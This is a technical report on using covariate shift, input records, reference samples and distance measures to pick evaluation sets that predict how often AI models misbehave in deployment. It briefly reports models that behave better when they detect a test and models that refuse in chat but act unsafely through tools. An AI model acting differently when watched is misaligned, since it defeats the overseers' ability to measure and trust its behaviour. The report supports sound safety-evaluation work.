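# Using covariate shift to choose evaluation sets that predict deployed AI misbehaviour rates

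## The prediction problem and the covariate-shift assumption

Developers test an AI model before release partly to learn how often it will misbehave once people use it. They run the model on evaluation sets, which are collections of inputs, and grade the outputs. A developer or auditor usually has several such sets, and they rarely give the same misbehaviour rate. Covariate shift means that the inputs differ between testing and deployment while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. When this assumption holds, an evaluator can work out which set best predicts the misbehaviour rate in deployment by comparing each set's inputs with deployment inputs, before anyone has graded an output from deployment.

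Suppose an outside auditor wants to forecast how often a chat model due for release next month will misbehave in deployment, and has three evaluation sets. The first comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from users who got free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for sharing their transcripts. The second is an agent benchmark such as SWE-Bench, where the model tries to resolve real software issues. The third is a set of hard prompts from past conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The auditor runs the new model on all three sets, grades the results with the same grader, and gets three misbehaviour rates. The auditor must then decide which of these rates to use in the forecast.

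The choice of evaluation set can change the estimated misbehaviour rate by two orders of magnitude. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's hard-prompt results next to rates from real ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the hard prompts about hate. In traffic, graders found disallowed hateful content in 39.0 of every 100,000 assistant turns, a rate nearly 150 times lower. A difference in grading may explain part of the gap, because the hard-prompt figure comes from a system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI warns in the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant that error rates on these prompts are "not representative of average production traffic". Hard prompts also serve another purpose, since OpenAI credits traditional evaluations with better coverage of rare but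 severe risks.

### The two rates and the gap between them

Let $x$ be an input, meaning everything the model receives before it responds (the conversation so far, any system instructions and any tool results). Evaluation set $k$ has input distribution $P_k$. The inputs the released model will receive have distribution $Q$. Nobody can observe $Q$ before release, so evaluators use a stand-in called the reference sample, such as recent ungraded traffic to an earlier model.

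The outcome relation $m(x)$ is the probability that the model misbehaves on input $x$. It is a probability because the model samples its responses, and one prompt can draw a harmless answer today and a harmful one tomorrow. Each $m$ belongs to one model, one grader and one kind of misbehaviour. The set's own rate and the deployed rate are then two averages of $m$:

$$r_k = \sum_x P_k(x)\,m(x), \qquad r_Q = \sum_x Q(x)\,m(x).$$

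To see what the covariate-shift assumption buys, let the model behave differently in the two settings for a moment, with $m_k$ in the test and $m_Q$ in deployment. Adding and subtracting $\sum_x Q(x)\,m_k(x)$ splits the gap in two:

$$r_k - r_Q = \sum_x m_k(x)\,[P_k(x) - Q(x)] \;+\; \sum_x Q(x)\,[m_k(x) - m_Q(x)].$$

Under covariate shift $m_k = m_Q$, so the last sum is zero. The whole gap then comes from the difference between $P_k$ and $Q$.

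For example, suppose a model misbehaves 10 times per 100,000 ordinary requests and 2,000 times per 100,000 requests for insulting text. Insult requests make up 90% of the hard set, 1% of the public chat set and 0.5% of deployment. The misbehaviour rate is then 1,801 per 100,000 on the hard set, about 30 on the chat set and about 20 in deployment. These rates differ only because the mix of requests differs. An evaluator who knew that insult requests make up 0.5% of deployment could calculate the deployed rate from the hard-set results by weighting each kind of request by its share of deployment.

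The formula also implies that an evaluation set can look very different from deployment and still give nearly the right rate. If the chat set has many recipes where deployment has many homework questions, and the model is equally safe on both, that difference adds nothing to the gap. The gap depends on whether the inputs differ where $m$ is unusually high or low, and errors of opposite sign can cancel.

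Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, separates two things we must know to predict deployed behaviour from an evaluation: the range of conditions the model will meet, and how its behaviour under those conditions would differ from its behaviour in the evaluation. The covariate-shift assumption narrows the second problem by treating a given input as equally risky in evaluation and deployment. The prediction then depends on knowing which inputs the model will receive in deployment and having tested every kind of them.

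### Covariate shift, label shift and outcome shift

To predict a misbehaviour rate without graded outputs from deployment, an evaluator has to assume that some part of the data distribution is the same in evaluation and deployment. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call the task impossible without such an assumption and describe two options. Covariate shift keeps $p(y \mid x)$ fixed while $p(x)$ changes, where $x$ is the input and $y$ is the outcome, here whether the model misbehaves. Label shift keeps $p(x \mid y)$ fixed while $p(y)$ changes.

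A chat assistant that gains new users is an ordinary case of covariate shift. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared English prompts in WildChat across time, user groups and nine locations. It measured the similarity between sets of prompts with MAUVE, a score on which values near 0 mean a large shift. The score averaged 0.54 between prompts from different periods and 0.05 between prompts from different locations. Users in Tokyo and California ask for different things, but if they send the same input to the same model, the chance of a bad answer is the same.

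The standard example of label shift comes from Lipton and colleagues, who imagine a classifier that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, trained on patients of whom 0.1% have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, so $p(x \mid y)$ has not changed, but the disease is far more common. This can change $p(y \mid x)$, because a patient with a cough is much more likely to have pneumonia during an epidemic than in summer. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption for clinical decision support, where symptoms reflect an underlying condition whose prevalence varies between populations.

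Which assumption suits a problem depends largely on whether $X$ causes $Y$ or $Y$ causes $X$. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf et al., 2012) uses the example of handwriting. A person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, so a program that reads digits is predicting a cause from its effect, and $P(Y \mid X)$ is sensitive to changes in $P(Y)$. A language model, by contrast, computes its output from its input, and its weights do not change because more people ask about tax. This is the best reason to begin from covariate shift when forecasting misbehaviour.

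Using the same model justifies the covariate-shift assumption only if $x$ contains everything the model responds to. The cough example shows the risk, because a cough is only a small part of a patient's condition. Suppose an evaluator records only the topic of each request, and the builders of a hard set chose chemistry prompts on which earlier models had failed. The chemistry prompts in that set are then more dangerous than those in everyday traffic, so the misbehaviour rate given the topic differs between the two even though the model is the same.

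That is one route to outcome shift, in which $m$ itself differs between test and deployment. Outcome shift is also called concept drift, which Schölkopf and colleagues gloss as "only function changes", and conditional shift, the term used in Ulichney and Coston's *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026). For example, a coding assistant whose tool calls all succeeded in the test may be deployed where a service times out halfway through the job. Williams and colleagues report that unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment, so the same user request can carry a higher risk in deployment. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it also produces outcome shift. An evaluator who compares user requests will see neither problem. Ulichney and Coston point out that the covariate-shift assumption cannot be tested directly with the data available in their setting, which include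 no outcomes from the target population. An evaluator has the same limitation before release.

### What "without deployment labels" rules out

The restriction covers only graded outputs of the new model in real use. The date of the forecast does not matter, so one made a week after release still qualifies if nobody involved has looked at the results.

The evaluator may still use ungraded inputs, such as logs of what people asked an earlier model, and may run the new model on any available inputs and grade its outputs. The evaluator may also use graded results from earlier models, both on the evaluation sets and in deployment, and these can be surprisingly useful. Williams and colleagues build two baselines from them. One predicts that each misbehaviour rate will stay where it was for the previous model. The other fits a line, on logarithmic scales, between results on deliberately difficult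 prompts and deployed rates for three earlier models, then uses it to forecast the new model's rate from its score on such prompts. The fit is fragile because it rests on only three points.

If the evaluator has a good reference sample, running the new model directly on it is sometimes better than choosing among other evaluation sets. OpenAI does this in deployment simulation, where it keeps real conversations up to a user's message and has the unreleased model write the next response. But outsiders cannot use these conversations because they are in private logs. Agents are harder to test this way because their tools may depend on files and services that no longer exist in the same state. An auditor may have only a breakdown of usage by topic, which can be compared with an evaluation set but can't be used as a prompt. Choosing among existing sets matters most in these cases.

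### Where the theory comes from

The idea comes from statistics, where the people or conditions observed in surveys and designed experiments often differ from the population of interest. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied how to fit a statistical model in that situation. If the model is misspecified, meaning no parameters reproduce the true relation, the best weight for each observation in large samples is the ratio of the input's density in the population to its density in the data. If the model is correctly specified, ordinary unweighted fitting is best.

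Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, extended the use of the density ratio from fitting to validation. Cross-validation holds back part of the training data and uses the errors there to choose between predictors. Under covariate shift, it estimates error on the training population rather than the test population. They weighted each held-back error by the density ratio and proved that this makes the estimate almost unbiased again, for any loss function and any learning method, provided that the ratio is finite and known. In a toy regression repeated 1,000 times, choosing a tuning parameter by weighted cross-validation gave an average test error of 0.077, compared with 0.356 for ordinary cross-validation and 0.069 for a choice made using the true test error.

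Both works take the data as given and look for a good predictor, whereas someone ranking evaluation sets has a finished model and is choosing the data. The mathematics of the gap carries over, but Shimodaira's result that a statistician with a correctly specified model can ignore the shift does not, because an average over the wrong inputs is wrong however good the model is. Seegmiller and Preum found that models they had tuned on one population's prompts lost 73% of comparisons, on average, to models tuned on prompts from the population being served. This measures the effect of training on the wrong prompts, not how far a fixed model's misbehaviour rate would move. Ulichney and Coston come closer, since they use unlabelled inputs to estimate how a finished model will perform on a new population. But they start from a single source population, and deciding which of several to trust needs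 a further criterion.

### Level, direction and order

That criterion depends on what the forecast is for. A developer with a limit on acceptable harm needs the value of $r_Q$ itself. A developer deciding whether an update is a step backwards may need to know only whether $r_Q$ rose or fell from the previous model. A customer choosing between models needs their ranking by $r_Q$. The best evaluation set can differ between these goals.

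Direction is often easier to get right than level, because a set's bias can largely cancel when the same set serves for both models. For an old and a new model, the change measured on set $k$ is

$$r_k^{\text{new}} - r_k^{\text{old}} = \sum_x P_k(x)\,[m_{\text{new}}(x) - m_{\text{old}}(x)].$$

If the new model is safer on every kind of input, any evaluation set will show an improvement. When it improves on some kinds and gets worse on others, whether a set shows an improvement depends on how much of each kind it contains.

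Williams and colleagues' figures for the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 show that results on hard prompts can move in the same direction as the deployed rate or in the opposite one. On hate, the share of unsafe answers to hard prompts rose from 2.1% to 5.7%, and the deployed rate also rose, from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000 turns. The hard-prompt shares were far above the deployed rates, but the direction of change was the same. On violent wrongdoing, the unsafe share rose from 2.1% to 2.9% while the deployed rate fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 turns. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on difficult requests, some taken from real traffic and some written by human testers trying to break the model. That result therefore doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra is also safer in ordinary use.

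A forecast can be close to the actual misbehaviour rate and still get the direction of change between models wrong. For sexual content, deployment simulation predicted a rate of 92.1 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, close to the realised 110.2. But the simulated rate fell from 100.3 for GPT-5.2, while the real rate rose from 88.7. The hard prompts correctly predicted an increase. The better evaluation set for this category therefore depends on whether the level or the direction matters more.

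The prediction problem also applies to how models rank against each other. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) argues that benchmarks for AI agents should be judged by predictive validity, the correlation between rankings on the benchmark and rankings on new cases. Its main evidence is a 149-team contest on industrial maintenance tasks, which measured task success, not misbehaviour. Among 20 entries in the planning track, public and hidden rankings correlated at 0.69, even though hidden scores averaged 11.3 points lower. In the execution track the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 entries the plausible range ran from about −0.64 to 0.45, too wide to tell whether the public ranking predicted the hidden one at all.

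## Choosing the input record and a sample of deployment inputs

Before comparing an evaluation set with deployment, an evaluator has to choose how to describe each input (the input record) and which inputs will represent deployment. The covariate-shift assumption can be true when the record contains everything the model receives but badly wrong when it contains only a topic label.

### What a complete context contains

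With a complete record, the outcome relation is stable by construction. Suppose the developer freezes the model's weights, the grader and the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the responses are. The model then produces each possible output $y$ in context $x$ with a fixed probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The grader marks the output as misbehaviour, $g(x,y)=1$, or not, $g(x,y)=0$. The probability of misbehaviour is

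$$m(x) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,g(x,y).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on whether $x$ came from a test or a user. This holds even for a model that behaves better when it detects a test. The model can only detect a test from something in its context, so the test context and the user's context are different inputs.

The argument works only if $x$ includes everything that can affect the output or its grade. For a chat assistant or an agent, that means:

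- the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions and comes before the conversation
- the conversation history, including the model's own earlier answers
- any memory that the product carries over from earlier conversations
- the definitions of the tools the model can call, and the responses those tools return
- files and images that the user attaches
- safety filters that can block or change a message before the model or the user sees it.

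Tool responses make the input harder to define because they arrive after the user's message. A web search returns different pages on different days, so the same message can lead to different contexts. An evaluator can either treat each call to the model as a separate input that includes all the tool responses so far, or include the state of the files and services behind the tools in $x$.

The sampling settings also include more than the temperature. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), the same prompt can produce different outputs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports Thinking Machines Lab's explanation that servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change how the hardware does the arithmetic. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the effect as a shift in the token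 probabilities, which could also matter at higher temperatures. If batches vary in the same way in the test and deployment, averaging over them gives a single $m$ again.

A difference in the surrounding software may matter more. Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and still got misbehaviour rates that differed from the real ones, so $m$ differed even with the same model and conversations. They suspect the main cause was a mismatch between their sampling pipeline and the one that served users, which they have since fixed.

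### How a partial record breaks the assumption

As in the earlier chemistry example, requests on one topic can differ in risk, and one reason is whether the model has tools. Suppose that on coding questions it misbehaves 5 times per 100,000 without tools and 300 times per 100,000 with them. Tools appear in 10% of the coding questions in the test and in 60% of those in deployment. The two rates per 100,000 are then

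$$0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 300 = 34.5 \quad\text{in the test,}$$
$$0.4 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 300 = 182 \quad\text{in deployment.}$$

If both collections consist entirely of coding questions, weighting on topic doesn't change the forecast, which stays at less than a fifth of the real rate. This is because the importance weight, which is an input type's share of deployment inputs divided by its share of test inputs, equals 1 for every item. If the evaluator adds tool availability to the record, items with tools get a weight of $0.6/0.1 = 6$ and the others get $0.4/0.9 \approx 0.44$, which gives a weighted rate of 182.

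The general rule follows from writing $z$ for the record. Many contexts share the same $z$, and the misbehaviour rate given $z$ is an average over them. The difference between the test and deployment averages is

$$m_k(z) - m_Q(z) = \sum_x m(x)\,[P_k(x \mid z) - Q(x \mid z)].$$

This is zero if all contexts with the same record are equally risky, or if the test and deployment contain those contexts in the same proportions. So an evaluator can safely leave out a feature that has no effect on the risk, or one that is equally common in the test and deployment among inputs with the same record. Tool availability meets neither condition in the example.

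Tools change behaviour in real models too. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, gave 11 models the same harmful requests, each with an image, with and without tools such as zooming and text recognition. Tools raised every model's rate of failing to refuse, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The rate rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. A fake zoom tool that returned the original image gave almost the same failure rate as a real one, so calling a tool seems to matter more than what the tool returns. Failures also became more common as models made more tool calls, which is a reason to record how many calls come before each response.

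These increases are much smaller than the sixty-fold gap in the invented example, but other tests show that results without tools can be almost useless for predicting behaviour with tools. *Same Intent, Different Actions* (2026) reports no unsafe behaviour without tools under any phrasing of the request. With tools, unsafe behaviour appeared and depended on the phrasing. Qwen3-8B had no violations on neutral requests but some on each of five other phrasings, such as urgent ones. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts and found that models would refuse an unsafe request in chat but carry it out through a tool call. In the worst cases, this happened with 66% of the requests refused in chat. All three studies concentrate on requests or situations with a safety risk, so they don't measure how much tools matter in everyday traffic.

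Statisticians have long known about this problem and call the missing feature an omitted variable. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) used US census data to train a model to predict who is employed in West Virginia, leaving education out of its inputs. Its accuracy was 70% there but 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. When they added education and retrained the model, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. An evaluator with a finished language model would add the missing feature to the record and would not need to retrain the model.

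An omitted variable can also change the recorded inputs, which makes the problem harder to notice. *When Shift Happens* (2025) explains that a change in one unobserved variable can cause both covariate shift and outcome shift. For example, if a new product attracts professional developers, coding questions become more common and a larger share of them involve tools. An evaluator who sees the rise in coding questions and reweights by topic may wrongly think this corrects the whole shift.

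### Why an embedding may not be enough

Many evaluators would represent each input with an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An embedding captures much more than a topic label, but an embedding of only the user's message leaves out the tools and the system prompt. Even an embedding of the full context may be similar for a safe request and a risky one.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a good theoretical reason not to assume that inputs close together in an embedding carry equal risk. In its economic model, an AI system has reliable knowledge at scattered points and has to guess in between, so its error is small near those points and large in the middle of the gaps. Users can't see where the points are, so two tasks that look alike can carry quite different risks. This is a theory about wrong answers, not a measurement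 of misbehaviour.

The embedding on which the test and deployment inputs look most alike may also be a poor choice, because an embedding can make two sets of inputs look similar by discarding the details that make one of them riskier. Cai and colleagues found a similar problem with DANN, a method that trains an image classifier to use features that look the same in the training data and the new data. On satellite images, DANN reduced the loss of accuracy due to differences in the features. But the relation between features and outcome became less stable, and DANN did no better on the new images than ordinary training.

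### Richer records and overlap

A richer record makes a stable outcome relation more plausible, but it makes overlap harder. Overlap means that every kind of input in deployment also has a positive chance of appearing in the evaluation set. A long conversation with its files and tool responses is practically unique, so no evaluation set will contain it. If the record is that detailed, the outcome relation is stable, but the evaluator has no matching test results.

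D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, analyse the same trade-off for researchers who compare people who did and did not receive a treatment. Recording more about each person makes the comparison more credible, but it also makes it easier to predict who got the treatment. Their results apply here if "treated" becomes "from deployment". Pool equal numbers of test and deployment inputs, and let $e(z)$ be the probability that an input with record $z$ came from deployment. Strict overlap requires

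$$\eta \le e(z) \le 1-\eta$$

for some fixed $\eta$ above zero. If $\eta = 0.1$, no kind of input can be more than nine times as common in one collection as in the other. No classifier, however good, can then identify the source of more than 90% of the inputs.

Strict overlap also limits how much the features can differ in total. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easy it is to tell two distributions apart, can be at most

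$$(1-2\eta)\,\ln\frac{1-\eta}{\eta} \approx 1.76 \quad\text{for } \eta = 0.1.$$

This divergence is a sum of non-negative terms, one for each feature, each measuring what that feature adds to the ones before it. For a record with 100 features, the terms can therefore average at most 0.018. Strict overlap on a very detailed record thus requires the test and deployment to be almost identical on most features, given the features before them.

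Evaluators need only part of this condition. The test has to cover the inputs that occur in deployment, but it may also contain inputs that never do, since these get a weight of zero. D'Amour and colleagues also describe an exception in which overlap on a short summary of the features is enough, provided the summary captures every difference between the two groups.

This suggests starting with a short record and adding features only when they matter. To test a feature, an evaluator can run the new model on the same requests with only that feature changed, such as whether tools are available. If the misbehaviour rate changes, and the feature is more common in deployment than in the test, the feature belongs in the record.

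### Where a reference sample can come from

The record can contain only what the evaluator knows about deployment inputs, so the choice also depends on the reference sample. Recent logs from an earlier model are usually the best source, because they contain full conversations from the product's own users. But even a developer rarely has all of them. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API through which other companies use the models, and the coding product Codex. For technical reasons, they also had to drop conversations with file attachments.

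Such exclusions can greatly distort the estimated rate. Suppose the remaining logs cover 70% of deployment and the model misbehaves there 20 times per 100,000 turns. If the rate is 100 per 100,000 in the excluded 30%, the overall rate is $0.7 \times 20 + 0.3 \times 100 = 44$ per 100,000, more than double the rate in the remaining logs. Checking the forecast after release won't reveal this error if the check uses the same filters, as it did in the ChatGPT study.

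Removing personal details can also change the inputs that remain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a higher simulated rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4. OpenAI believes its process for removing identifying details may have caused false positives in this category and affected the two models differently.

Outsiders can use public chat collections such as WildChat. These also contain full conversations, so an auditor can run any company's model on them. However, WildChat's requests are no longer recent, and forecasts from it were less accurate than those from recent ChatGPT logs, though still informative. Williams and colleagues caution that they compared WildChat only with ChatGPT traffic, so public collections might predict the behaviour of agents less well.

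Sometimes the only evidence about deployment inputs is a published breakdown of usage, such as the share of conversations about coding or health. An evaluator can weight a test set to match these shares, but can't add tools or conversation length to the input record unless the publisher reports them for each topic.

For a product that does not exist yet, the evaluator has to state an assumed mixture of uses, and it's best to try several. In the coding example, if the developer expects tools in between 40% and 80% of questions, the forecast ranges from 123 to 241 per 100,000. That range reflects uncertainty about the product, so running more tests on the model won't narrow it.

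### Turns, conversations and time

The reference sample also needs a sampling unit, such as the turn, the conversation or the user. Suppose 90 of every 100 conversations contain 2 assistant turns and the other 10 contain 42. The long conversations then supply 420 of the 600 turns, or 70%. If the model misbehaves 10 times per 100,000 turns in short conversations and 50 times in long ones, the rate over all turns is 38 per 100,000. An evaluator who picks conversations at random, and then one turn from each, would measure a rate of 14. About 230 of every 100,000 conversations contain at least one case of misbehaviour. Sampling by user gives yet another rate, because it counts someone who writes once a month as much as someone who writes all day.

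The right reference sample depends on the rate the evaluator wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues report misbehaviour per 100,000 assistant turns and sampled turns uniformly from ChatGPT logs. From WildChat, they sampled random conversations and regenerated the last assistant turn of each. The WildChat sample therefore gives long conversations less weight than the ChatGPT sample does, and it includes only their last assistant turns.

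Choosing the period is also a compromise. A long window covers more kinds of use and evens out seasonal changes such as school holidays, but a short, recent one should be closer to what the new model will receive. The GPT-5.2 conversations in the ChatGPT study ran from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, and the GPT-5.4 traffic used to check the forecast began almost six weeks later, on 12 March. Williams and colleagues now think more recent conversations might have worked better. For a typical category, misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. OpenAI was also changing system prompts during these periods, so changes in what users asked may explain only part of the variation.

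Even perfect logs only show how people used the old model. Users may give a more capable model harder jobs, and connecting it to their email or bank allows requests that nobody could have made before. Williams and colleagues say that their results are not evidence that the method handles such abrupt changes. An evaluator who expects new uses has to write or collect inputs for them and state what share of deployment they will make up, because leaving them out implicitly sets that share to zero.

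### Weighting safety benchmarks by prevalence

Published usage shares can also make existing safety benchmarks more informative. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of outputs that pass or fail. This treats a failure on a common kind of request like a failure on a rare one. They propose to multiply each category's failure rate by how often such requests occur in real use:

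$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}.$$

They illustrate the idea with refusal rates from the safety benchmark AIR 2024 and prevalences from WildChat. The results for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, are below.

| Category | Requests not refused | Prevalence in WildChat | Calibrated frequency per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1,150 |
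| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |

The model refuses sexual and violent requests at similar rates, but the calibrated frequency is almost ten times higher for sexual content. Weighting can also change which model looks safer overall. In the same data, Claude 3 Opus refuses 85.1% of requests when the four categories count equally, and the smaller Llama 3 8B refuses 82.9%. Weighted by prevalence, the four frequencies add up to about 2,000 per 100,000 for Opus and 1,370 for Llama. Opus's total is higher because it refuses fewer sexual requests.

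In this report's terms, this is a covariate-shift correction with the harm category as the record. It is accurate only if a request in a given category is as likely to cause a failure in WildChat as in AIR 2024, which is doubtful. Yu and colleagues cite research in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" split into different groups, including practical planning and fictional role-play. It also found that some harmless prompts lead to harmful answers, and the four categories may leave out such prompts altogether. The calculation shows that prevalence matters, which is all Yu and colleagues claim, but the frequencies are not reliable forecasts.

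Prevalence weighting can also be used to estimate total harm rather than the misbehaviour rate. In a second example, Yu and colleagues studied how chatbots respond to US teenagers in suicide-attempt scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time, but the estimated harm was about 14 times greater for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The harm estimate is useful to a public health agency, but not to a parent deciding which chatbot is safer.

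### When to run the reference inputs directly

An evaluator who can run the new model on the reference inputs and grade the outputs can estimate the deployed rate directly. If the true rate is 20 per 100,000, a sample of 100,000 turns should contain about 20 cases, with a standard error of about 4.5. Comparing these inputs with those in other evaluation sets would add assumptions and gain little.

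Comparison becomes worthwhile when private logs rule this out. It also helps when grading takes a lot of work, for example because experts have to read long agent transcripts, and graded results already exist for another set. The misbehaviour may also be too rare to find in ordinary traffic. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing one. A test set with many more risky inputs could find such failures, and weighting could then scale the result down to their real frequency. Finally, the coming use may differ from the logs, in which case even a perfect estimate for the old inputs could be wrong for the new ones.

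Running an agent on old inputs also requires recreating its tools. An unreleased model can't safely act on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tool responses for coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then compared pairs of real and simulated sessions and tried to identify the real one. It chose the simulated session in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator lacked these resources and in 49.5% when the simulator had them. Guessing would give 50%.

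The simulation is convincing, but it covers only employees' work. Outside users and their tasks differ, so OpenAI treats its results from these sessions mainly as evidence about its own internal use.

### The model's rate and the system's rate

Forecasters also have to specify whether a forecast includes the safeguards around the model. OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns would potentially violate its harassment policy. This rate is for the model alone. ChatGPT has other layers of protection, so OpenAI expects users to encounter fewer violations.

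If $s(x)$ is the probability that the safeguards stop a violating output in context $x$, the rate for the whole system is

$$r_{\text{system}} = \sum_x Q(x)\,m(x)\,[1-s(x)].$$

If the safeguards stopped 80% of violations of every kind, the rate would fall from 56 to about 11 per 100,000. But a filter may catch blatant threats and miss subtle ones. It may then stop a different share of violations on a hard test set than in deployment, even if the evaluator has estimated the model's own rate perfectly. Safeguards can also change the inputs, because users may rephrase blocked requests and try again.

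Which rate to forecast depends on who will use the result. A company that plans to build its own product on GPT-5.5 may not have ChatGPT's safeguards, so it should start from the model's rate and adjust for its own safeguards. Someone who wants to know what ChatGPT users will encounter needs the system's rate. An evaluator checking a forecast after release has to measure the rate that was forecast, or a difference caused by safeguards will look like a forecasting error.

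## Measuring how far each evaluation set is from deployment

Once an evaluator has an input record and a reference sample, they can measure how much each evaluation set differs from deployment without any grading. The result is usually one number per set, its distance from deployment. These distances reveal gross mismatches, but they guarantee almost nothing about misbehaviour as rare as the kinds that AI companies track, and the nearest set can give a worse forecast than a distant one.

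### Four ways to compare inputs

The simplest way to compare an evaluation set with deployment is to sort inputs from both into the same categories and take the difference in share for each category. Half the sum of the absolute differences is the total variation distance, which is the share of inputs in one collection that would have to change category to match the other. If the evaluation set is half coding and half writing, and deployment is 30% coding and 70% writing, the distance is $(0.2+0.2)/2 = 0.2$. This method shows which categories differ, but it misses every difference within a category, such as whether coding questions come with tools.

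A domain classifier can use the whole record. The evaluator pools equal numbers of test and deployment inputs, labels each with its source, trains a classifier on part of the pool to predict the label, and measures its accuracy $a$ on the rest. An accuracy of 50% means the classifier found no usable difference. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) shows how to convert the classifier's error into a distance, which equals $2a-1$ on a scale from 0 to 1. An accuracy of 75% therefore gives a distance of 0.5.

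The classifier can learn patterns that have no bearing on safety. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell evaluations from real traffic, it relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called solution.py. A domain classifier could use such cues to separate two collections almost perfectly, even if format had no effect on misbehaviour. Low accuracy, in turn, may not mean the collections are similar, because the classifier may be weak or have too little data.

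Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no trained classifier. It starts from a similarity score $k$, which is high for two inputs whose embeddings are close, and compares averages over pairs:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ come from the test, and $y$ and $y'$ from deployment. If the two distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. Small groups of inputs barely affect the MMD. If 99% of deployment inputs are like those in the test and 1% are of a new kind, the MMD between test and deployment is only 1% of the MMD between the test and the new kind.

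The Fréchet distance summarises each collection of embeddings by its mean $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the embeddings spread out:

$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_k - \mu_Q \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_k + \Sigma_Q - 2(\Sigma_k \Sigma_Q)^{1/2}\right).$$

A distance based on the mean and covariance of the embedded inputs detects a change in the typical input or in the variety of inputs. But it is zero for two collections with the same mean and covariance, even if one contains a small cluster of dangerous requests that the other lacks. Like MMD, it ignores anything the embedding leaves out.

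### What a distance guarantees

Total variation gives the most general guarantee. For full inputs, it is

$$\text{TV}(P_k,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P_k(x)-Q(x)|.$$

Under covariate shift, the gap between the two misbehaviour rates is $\sum_x m(x)[P_k(x)-Q(x)]$. Among inputs that are more common in the test, the differences in brackets add up to TV. Among inputs that are more common in deployment, they add up to minus TV, because both distributions sum to one. Since $m(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, the gap is largest when the model always misbehaves on one group and never on the other. Therefore

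$$|r_k - r_Q| \le \text{TV}(P_k,Q).$$

An evaluator who knows that $m$ always lies between $a$ and $b$ can use a tighter bound, because the gap is then at most $(b-a)$ times the distance. In the earlier example, insult requests made up 1% of the chat set and 0.5% of deployment, so the distance was 0.005 and the general bound allows a gap of up to 500 per 100,000. Knowing that the risk is always between 10 and 2,000 per 100,000 cuts this to about 10, which is the actual gap. However, a single prompt that reliably makes the model misbehave brings $b$ close to 1, which loosens the bound again.

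Other distances come from assuming that $m$ changes smoothly. Razoux Schultz, Loog and Mohajerin Esfahani (2018), in *Distance Based Source Domain Selection for Sentiment Classification*, describe a family of distances of the form

$$d_{\mathcal F}(P_k,Q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \left|\mathbb{E}_{P_k}[f] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f]\right|.$$

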